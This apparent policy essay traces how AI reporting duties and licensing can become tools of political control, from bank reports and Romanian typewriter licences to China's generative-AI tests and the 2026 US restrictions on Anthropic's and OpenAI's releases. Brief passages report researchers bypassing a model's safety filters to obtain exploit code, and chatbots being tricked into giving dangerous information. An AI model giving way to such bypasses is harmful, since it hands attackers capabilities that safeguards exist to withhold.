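The steps are much the same as OpenAI's: software flags a conversation, the company takes action, and officials are informed. The systems differ in what counts as a threat and whether the company may choose not to report it. A government that wanted reports on dissidents could use the existing system and would only need to change the definition of a threat and make reporting compulsory.

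Federal law does require American companies to report one kind of content, child sexual abuse material, to a national clearing house, NCMEC, when they find it. OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 300 times the rate of its referrals for violence. The legal duty explains only part of this difference. Software can reliably match known images, but identifying a threat requires telling it apart from a story, a joke or an outburst.

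### What banks report about their customers

Banks have filed compulsory reports on customers for decades. In the United States, they must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction above a certain size, usually $5,000, involves a crime. The law protects banks from being sued for filing one and forbids them to tell the customer. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them.

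The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that kept track, investigators followed up on a median of 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 600 led to contact from an investigator.

The institute wants lighter rules, and its figure understates how much the reports are used, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020 and estimated that 72% had used reports filed under the bank secrecy law in their investigations. A report that nobody follows up at first may still matter years later, when somebody searches for the customer's name. This makes the database more useful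 against crime, but also more dangerous if a government uses it to look for opponents.

Banks file so many reports because silence can be very expensive. Let *p* be the probability that a transaction is criminal, *F* the fine for failing to report a crime, and *c* the cost of a report. A bank that wants to save money will report whenever

*p* > *c* / *F*

If filing a report costs a bank $200 and the fine for failing to report a crime is $1 million, the bank will report any transaction with more than a one in 5,000 chance of being criminal. Doubling the fine lowers that threshold to one in 10,000. In a 2011 paper, the economist Előd Takáts called this over-reporting "crying wolf". In his model, higher fines can leave investigators with less useful information, because serious cases are harder to find among so many reports. Banks do face large penalties. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay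 about $3 billion over failures in its money-laundering controls.

The same calculation applies to AI companies, and lawsuits can take the place of fines. A referral takes some staff time and may lose OpenAI some users' trust, while failing to make one can lead to lawsuits from grieving families and a provincial government. This gives OpenAI a reason to lower its threshold even if Canada never makes reporting compulsory. At about 200 referrals a quarter, OpenAI does not yet seem to be reporting everything it can, but it has published no earlier total for comparison.

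Governments have also used financial rules against their opponents. In 2020, Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for data on 37 organisations and 20 people, including investigative journalists and human rights groups. That year, Turkey passed a law that it presented as a measure against financing weapons of mass destruction. The law also let the interior minister suspend the leaders of civil society groups facing terrorism charges. In Russia, investigators opened a money-laundering case against Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation in 2019, and the authorities froze its accounts. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards for such rules, acknowledged in 2021 that governments had misapplied its standards to non-profit groups, and it narrowed the standard for those groups in 2023.

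Banks in a democracy have also frozen protesters' accounts. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers against truckers and others blockading Ottawa in protest at Covid rules. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding some C$8 million, without court orders, partly using names the police supplied. They soon unfroze the accounts, and a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the government had not been justified in using those powers. The banks could act within days because they already knew who their customers were.

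### Self-censorship

People may change what they type if they think the police could read it. Researchers call this a chilling effect. They got a chance to measure it in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing what Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had disclosed about American internet surveillance.

Jon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined how often people read 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Penney chose the articles from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Using 32 months of data, he compared the level and trend of monthly views before and after June 2013. Views had been rising before then, but they fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and then kept declining. Penney found no similar break in other groups of articles.

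Other things changed besides the Snowden disclosures. The Hamas article drew a huge number of views during the Gaza conflict of November 2012, which raised the count for the period before the disclosures, although Penney still found a drop after removing that article. The view counts also left out Wikipedia's mobile site at a time when readers were moving to phones, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. The long decline is therefore weaker evidence than the sudden drop, and the exact percentage is only a rough estimate.

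A study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker deals with some of these problems. They used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries, and had people rate how likely each term was to get somebody into trouble. After June 2013, searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell relative to others, which a general change in Google use could not explain. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell.

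In an experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government monitored the internet. Among those reminded, people who believed that most others disagreed with them became less willing to give their opinion on Facebook. This is close to the preference falsification Kuran described. But Stoycheff measured only what people said they would do, and the sample was small.

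None of these studies involved chatbots. The effect on chatbot users could be larger, because they tell chatbots things they would never put in a search box and so have more to hide, or smaller, because many may not know that someone else can read their conversations. Al-Sibai described widespread anger when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might tell the police about users who made threats, but that anger does not show that people changed what they typed.

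If users do become more careful, the harm would extend beyond dissidents. Somebody with violent thoughts who stops confiding in a chatbot will not trigger a referral or be directed to a crisis line.

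## How the power to grant licences becomes political control

Officials gain leverage from a licence partly through the conditions they attach to it. When Parliament began licensing English alehouses in 1552, for example, it expected publicans to prevent disorder among their customers. A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcast regulator, recounts this in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). Governments have gained political control through licences mainly by setting conditions on content, restricting a tool, requiring special equipment, or threatening to refuse or not renew a licence.

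### Conditions on content: English printing, 1662–1695

Charles II returned to the English throne in 1660, after a civil war and eleven years of republican rule. Two years later his Secretary of State told the House of Commons that the king blamed the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" for much of the rebellion. Parliament passed the Licensing Act nine days later. The government could already ban a book or punish its author but, as *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) explains, it wanted to control texts before they were printed.

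England's Licensing of the Press Act 1662 prohibited printing almost anything without a licence. Different officials licensed books on different subjects, and from August 1663 Roger L'Estrange, the Surveyor of the Press, licensed most books outside law, state affairs, religion, medicine and scholarship. The government relied partly on the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, to enforce the act. Printers had to enter new works in the company's register, and its officers could search for unlicensed books. In return, the act protected the company's monopolies. L'Estrange thought the guild was poorly suited to enforcing the act, because its own members were printing many of the illegal books.

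The act lapsed in 1679, returned in 1685 and expired for good in 1695. The House of Lords wanted to renew it, but on 17 April 1695 the House of Commons approved 18 reasons for refusing. Several of them describe how a licensing official can abuse an ordinary power:

- The act banned "offensive" books without defining the word. The Commons gave the example of James II, the Catholic king whom Parliament had replaced six years earlier. Had he stayed on the throne, they evidently meant, his licensers would have found attacks on Catholicism offensive.
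- It set no fee for a licence, so licensers could charge what they liked.
- It set no deadline for inspecting imported books, which could rot at the customs house while the importer went bankrupt.
- It let officials search any house, day or night, if they suspected that it contained unlicensed books.
- It let judges impose any punishment short of death or mutilation.

Most of the other reasons concerned trade. The Stationers' Company had a monopoly on many classical authors, and scholars had to buy its expensive and inaccurate editions. The philosopher John Locke, whose friend Edward Clarke presented the reasons to the Commons, called the company's members "lazy" and "ignorant". Deazley concludes that the arguments had little to do with freedom of speech. But the complaints about trade and censorship were related, because the same clause served both the censor and the monopolist. Nobody could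 print a book before registering it, so the company could block "all innocent and useful Books", as the Commons put it, either to prevent competition or because it disliked the contents.

Locke also argued that people should be free to print whatever they would be free to speak, and answer for it afterwards if they broke the law, as quoted in Free Speech History's *1695*. That is roughly the system that followed. The government turned to prosecuting people for seditious libel, including Daniel Defoe, according to the Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005). These prosecutions could be harsh, but the government had to bring each case in court, usually after people had read the book.

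### Control of tools: Romanian typewriters

The English act also applied to equipment. A blacksmith who made ironwork for a printing press had to notify the Stationers' Company or pay £5. Romania's communist government went much further with a decree on typewriters. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* reports that the decree took effect on 28 April 1983. Its stated purpose was to stop people from typing anti-communist leaflets.

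According to Pessimists Archive's *Remember Typewriter Licenses?*, anyone who wanted to buy or keep a typewriter had to apply to the police in writing, and successful applicants then had to submit a sample of the machine's letters and numbers. Typewriters differ slightly in the shape, wear and alignment of their type, so the police could compare an anonymous leaflet with the samples, much as Moscow's cameras compare a face with stored images. The Associated Press's *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) adds that owners had to register every year and explain why they needed a typewriter.

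The police could use a sample from a typewriter only if they knew who had the machine, so the decree banned private sales, rentals and use outside the owner's home. Owners had 24 hours to report a loss or theft. The police could refuse a licence to anyone with a criminal record or anyone they considered "a danger to public order or state security". If they withdrew a licence, the owner could appeal once. Otherwise, the owner had ten days to sell the typewriter to a state shop.

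Pessimists Archive tells this story as a warning against AI licensing and does not cite a source for the rules, though the other two accounts support the outline. None of the three gives figures for how many leaflets the police traced. Even if they traced very few, the decree would have been a burden, because the police could now take away any novelist's or accountant's typewriter.

### Technical conditions: Russian telecom companies

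Russia uses an equipment condition in its telecom licences to conduct surveillance. To operate lawfully, a telephone or internet company has to install SORM, a system that gives the security service, the FSB, direct access to the company's network. The company pays for the equipment and agrees an installation plan with the FSB. Since 2018, companies have also had to store the contents of calls and messages for up to six months.

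To tap a phone in a democracy, the police normally send a court order to the telephone company, whose staff start the tap. Russian law also requires a court order, but the FSB need not show it to the company, and its officers can start the tap themselves. Nobody at the company can therefore count the taps or question one that looks unlawful. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a case brought by the head of a publishing company, the European Court of Human Rights called this arrangement "particularly prone to abuse" and found that it violated the right to private life. Zakharov did not have to prove that anyone had listened to his calls, which would have been nearly impossible.

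Companies rarely refuse to install SORM, even though it costs them some money and compromises their customers' privacy, because refusing would put their whole business at risk. *The Red Web* (2015), by Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, describes an exception. In the late 1990s Nail Murzakhanov, who ran a small internet provider in Volgograd, refused to give the FSB unrestricted access to his customers' traffic. The communications ministry threatened his licence but backed down after he went to court. Few others followed his example.

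### Refusal and non-renewal: broadcasters

A government can also wait for a critic's licence to expire and then refuse to renew it. RCTV, a private Venezuelan television channel, had been on air since 1953. In December 2006 President Hugo Chávez announced that the government would not renew its licence, accusing the channel of supporting a failed coup against him in 2002. RCTV lost its frequency to a new state channel on 27 May 2007.

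The accusation had some basis, since RCTV had backed the opposition and kept news of Chávez's supporters off the air as the coup collapsed. But Venevisión, a rival whose licence expired on the same day, had also sided with the opposition in 2002. It had since softened its coverage of the government, and it got a new licence. In 2015 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the government's real aim had been to silence a critical channel. The court ordered Venezuela to restore RCTV's licence, but Venezuela did not comply.

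In Hungary, the Media Council, whose members the governing party had chosen, refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a Budapest talk station critical of Viktor Orbán's government, when it expired in February 2021. The council's reason was that the station had repeatedly broken reporting rules, for example by submitting figures on its music quotas late. A Budapest court upheld the refusal. Klubrádió then applied for the frequency as a new bidder, and the council rejected it over its finances and small errors in its application. The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's highest court in 2022, arguing that losing a frequency was a disproportionate penalty for the violations and that Hungary had applied its media law in a discriminatory way. Klubrádió has survived on the internet, where it does not need a frequency.

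In the United States, officials quickly got a television programme suspended without refusing anyone a licence. On 17 September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, criticised the comedian Jimmy Kimmel on a podcast for remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said that broadcasters could act "the easy way or the hard way", and that there would be more work for the FCC if they did not. Within hours Nexstar, which owns many local stations, said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme, and the ABC network suspended it.

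American broadcast licences last eight years, and the FCC hardly ever refuses to renew one. But Nexstar also needed the FCC's approval to buy a rival, Tegna, for $6.2 billion. Carr denied threatening anyone's licence and said the companies had made business decisions. They may have had several reasons, but the timing strongly suggests that Carr's words mattered. ABC brought Kimmel back after six days, following protests and cancelled subscriptions.

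The Brookings article describes the opposite problem at the FCC. In its author's experience, broadcasters gradually shed many of their duties to the public, and the FCC's licences came to protect the companies that held them. The two accounts can both be true, because a regulator can be too weak to make an industry serve the public and still have great influence over one company that wants a merger approved.

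American law limits such pressure. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, who headed New York's Department of Financial Services, urged insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun lobby. The NRA claimed that she had also privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the NRA's freedom of speech. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not try to punish or suppress speech through conduct that people could reasonably take, in context, as a threat to use government power. Relevant evidence includes the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official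 mentioned consequences.

Some of the NRA's insurance did break New York law, so Vullo had legitimate grounds for enforcement. The court objected to using those grounds to suppress the NRA's views. Carr's remarks would probably fare badly under the same test, but a court can apply it only if somebody sues, and the companies under pressure have the most to lose by suing. In Vullo's case, the NRA sued rather than the insurers. It had won no damages by 2025, when an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. The department she headed will keep New York's register of frontier AI developers.

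### China's licences for generative AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs a working AI licensing system that includes political tests. The CAC's main job is to control online content. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the science ministry led China's national AI plan in its early years, and the CAC played only a marginal role. The CAC became more important once software could write text that millions of people might read.

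A generative AI product in China must be on two lists, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The older list is the algorithm registry, which dates from 2022 and also covers software such as recommendation systems. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* counted 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies on it by April 2025, with each tool's name, province, function and approval date. The second list is for generative AI services.

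The second list grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025) and 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 31 October 2026 it had 1,245, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that use an approved model (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The duty applies to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which could describe almost any public chatbot.

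A company that wants approval for its own model goes through these steps:

1. It tests the model, or hires somebody to do so, and writes a report. The first detailed rules, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), require the signatures of the company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legality if it does the assessment itself.
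2. It applies to the local CAC office. Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* explains that, for the algorithm registry, this office forwards applications to the central CAC for final approval.
3. Officials test the model themselves. Their questions cover political topics and Xi Jinping, as Euronews (2024) reported.
4. If the model passes, the CAC publishes its name, and the service has to display its filing number.

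The 2024 rules also required companies that build on somebody else's model to use an approved one. Refusing or withdrawing approval for one popular model could therefore affect hundreds of products.

#### The tests

The current national standard for generative AI replaced the 2024 rules on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) kept the same three tests:

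| Test | Minimum number of questions prepared | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000, covering 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Press accounts have sometimes merged the first two. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) applies the 95% figure to the 2,000 questions, but a model may answer those if its answers are acceptable.

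A model must answer questions on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", and its answers must pass the test for safe content. A cautious developer might prefer a chatbot that never discusses politics, and the CAC limited refusals to prevent this, as Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* explains.

Sampling gives companies a reason to censor more than the standard requires. To pass, a model must refuse at least 285 of 300 randomly sampled questions that it should refuse. A model that refuses 95% of such questions overall would pass only about 57% of the time, while one that refuses 97% would pass about 98% of the time. A company that does not want its launch to depend on luck will therefore aim well above 95%, and higher still if it cannot predict what officials will ask.

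Officially, the refusal rates are now only guidance, because the 2025 standard puts them in an appendix marked "for reference". Regulators have asked for much more than the published minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

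#### What companies do to pass

Companies do much of this work before training. They must reject a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 items from the remaining data, and 96% of those items must be clean. Companies also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it every week. According to Asia Business Daily, some add software that replaces a chatbot's answers as it gives them.

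A company may not know why its model failed the test. According to NBC Chicago, an employee of an AI firm in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after months of "guessing and adjusting". Specialist agencies now coach companies for the test, 9to5Mac reported. Beijing's city government also introduced one-to-one guidance, and said in February 2026 that the average filing took two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). The guidance makes the system easier to use, but it also means developers learn from private conversations with the authorities what is acceptable.

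Foreign companies also have to adapt. Apple contracted with Alibaba for its AI features in China. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a 9 November report that Apple had completed a filing to extend those features to tablets and laptops.

The standard contains technical conditions that resemble Russia's. A model that runs on a user's own phone must keep safety logs that the system can upload or export. The standard does not require companies to send these logs to the police, but it removes some of the privacy people might expect from a model that works without the internet. China also requires labels that make AI-generated text and images traceable, much as Romanian police wanted type samples so they could trace typed pages. The labels make it easier to punish whoever spreads the material, according to Woo (2025), in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*.

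#### Ordinary safety aims

Many of the 31 risks would appear in any country's rules. They include discrimination, invasion of privacy, defamation, theft of trade secrets and unreliable medical advice. Companies must check models for hidden backdoors, accept complaints, and let parents limit children's use. They must also let users stop them from training on their conversations, within four clicks if the setting is in a menu. The 2024 rules also urged caution about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons. The main text of the 2025 standard does not repeat this warning. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that rules announced in April 2026 bar providers of humanlike chatbots from giving users' interaction data to third parties.

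These aims are partly sincere. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Woo that political content is the party's priority, but that some officials care deeply about AI's effects on children. Researchers outside China find that Chinese chatbots produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to encourage self-harm. However, users writing in English can trick them into giving dangerous information more easily than they can trick American models.

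A single approval covers both political content and other harms. The first group of risks in the standard includes "incitement to subvert state power" and harm to the "national image" as well as terrorism and pornography. When the CAC delays a model, outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed on pornography or on politics. The CAC's announcements list only the services it has approved, so they do not show how many it rejected.

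Scholars disagree about whether to call this licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who writes that many firms now merely register their security assessments, with Sheehan, who found that regulators in practice treated registration more like licensing. Sheehan's description fits better for companies with their own public models, since officials test those models and can keep them off the market. Zhang's fits the 955 applications built on models the CAC had already approved. The many approvals suggest that the CAC does not want to stop the industry. It can shape models without refusing many, because developers do most of the censoring before they apply.

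### What makes a licence political

All these cases involve some abuse or political test, so they can't be used to estimate how often licensing goes wrong. The FCC alone oversees more than three million licences, most of which have no political significance. Driving tests are compulsory in most countries, and examiners rarely ask candidates what they think of the government. They give a fixed test to a huge number of people whose opinions they don't know, and drivers who pass seldom have to deal with them again.

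Vague criteria make abuse easier. English licensers could decide what was "offensive", Romanian police could decide what was dangerous, and Chinese officials can decide what harms the national image. But Klubrádió lost its frequency over rules that were quite precise. If there are so many rules that most companies eventually break one, officials can enforce them selectively, however clearly the rules are written. Venevisión and RCTV were similar companies but received different decisions. An honest regulator should be able to explain such a difference without mentioning the companies' opinions.

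Short licence terms give officials more opportunities to apply pressure. Romanian typewriter owners had to justify themselves every year, whereas RCTV's licence had lasted 20 years. A long licence protects its holder less if the holder regularly needs permission for something else, as Nexstar did. A rule requiring approval for each new AI model would leave developers especially exposed. A company that released a model every six months would need approval 16 times during one eight-year broadcast licence. Officials could put pressure on the company without refusing approval, because a two-month delay could be enough for it to lose its lead over competitors.

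A right of appeal helps only if the appeal is independent and fast. Romania allowed one appeal, and a court heard Klubrádió's case. RCTV won eight years after it lost its frequency, too late for the ruling to help much. Murzakhanov did better because he challenged the ministry while his company was still operating.

Licensing is also easier to use for political control when there are few licence holders. An official with a million applications has little time to consider each applicant's politics, although software could change that. A licensing office for frontier AI would deal with perhaps ten companies, and its staff would know their owners and political donations well.

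## Federal control of model releases in the United States in 2026

No American law requires a company to get a licence before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026 federal officials kept two new models from the public for nearly three weeks and delayed a third. The first two belonged to Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon in court since March, so critics suspected that the government was using a security power to punish a company it disliked.

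### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

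Judge Rita Lin recounted what happened next in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label means that a supplier endangers national security, while using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the label and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

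Congress created the label in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems. In a memo, a Pentagon official claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But nobody disputed in court that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. The official also complained in the memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the same official emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".

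The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years, during which it also gave Anthropic a high security clearance. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She drew partly on *NRA v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court case on informal pressure. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

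Anthropic also had to sue in Washington, because the Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws. AEI, a think tank, says this partly explains the different rulings.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct it covers | An adversary's | A supplier's, even without a bad motive, in the majority's view |
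| Interim ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: left the label in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by two votes to one |

In April the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security tasks. The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

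This reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in a supplier might be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. All large language models are somewhat unpredictable, so the label would depend on whether the government trusted the supplier. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling also leaves other contractors less certain of their own position. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges used a dictionary to define key terms even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

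On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

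### Executive Order 14409

The supply chain label limited who could buy from Anthropic, but the company could still release any model publicly. Officials became more interested in releases in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their systems. White House officials were soon talking with Amodei about cooperating on Mythos, while government lawyers defended the label in court.

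On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives in full. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The framework would then work in three steps:

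1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If so, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public might wait longer. If a company released a covered model every six months, government access alone could take up a sixth of the time between releases.

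The order also states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one anyway without authority from Congress, and predicted that the courts would stop any attempt.

If some models are dangerous, a voluntary system may fail to catch them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems would attract attackers.

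### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong filters for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

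The order was about foreigners, but it shut out Americans too because export controls can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California as an export to that person's home country. Millions of foreign nationals live in the United States, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking internet addresses abroad. Because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everybody.

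The directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down entirely. An official's comments to Axios, quoted by Transformer, give this some support. The official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and wanted the model "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences. That reason would apply to American users as much as to foreigners.

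The choice of tool also affected Anthropic's chances in court. Lin's ruling against the supply chain label rested partly on the general law that lets judges set aside arbitrary agency decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of that law. A company can still challenge an export control as unconstitutional, but it is much harder to challenge the government's evidence.

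The government's power to block access through orders like this one also gives companies a commercial reason to build a register of their users' citizenship, even if no law requires one. A company that already knew every customer's citizenship could have kept serving Americans in June. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig tells AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

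### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company had done and promised by then:

- It trained a new filter that blocks the bypass behind the directive more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests.
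- It will give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release.
- It will notify the government quickly of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.

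Anthropic describes some of the promises as existing practice and others as its own proposals, and does not say that the government made any of them a condition. They still partly serve the purpose of the "voluntary" framework. The notices about misuse resemble the incident reports under state law, but no statute defines what the notices must contain. The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still coordinating with it on which other partners could have access.

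### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the government's request, released them only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Accounts of the government's role differ. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) writes that the federal government vetted the partners, and PYMNTS that the administration approved them. OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. According to RANE, OpenAI added that this way of deciding who gets access should not become normal in the long run.

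On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, treats this as the moment when government approval of releases became an established practice in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may also have agreed with the government about the risk, but it would have had good reason to consent either way.

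Nobody outside the process could check what standard GPT-5.6 had to meet. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted in July that the government had not released the framework's procedures, standards or definitions. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it, and several senators wrote to ask for details. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models were covered, who could see the framework, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent criticism. By November Anthropic had newer versions of both Fable and Mythos, and without the framework outsiders cannot tell what rules applied to them.

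### Security concern or punishment

Officials had some reason to be afraid. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the unfiltered model is better at such work than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem.

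The timing also fits a security motive. Executive Order 14409 had given agencies until 2 July to prioritise the defence of federal computer systems, and the controls ended on 30 June. That is roughly what the official who spoke to Axios had predicted, although the dates could be a coincidence. The delay of GPT-5.6 suggests a general worry about powerful models, because OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the government and had signed its own deal with the Pentagon in February. Officials may have treated Anthropic more harshly because it had turned down a request before it received an order, whereas OpenAI agreed to one.

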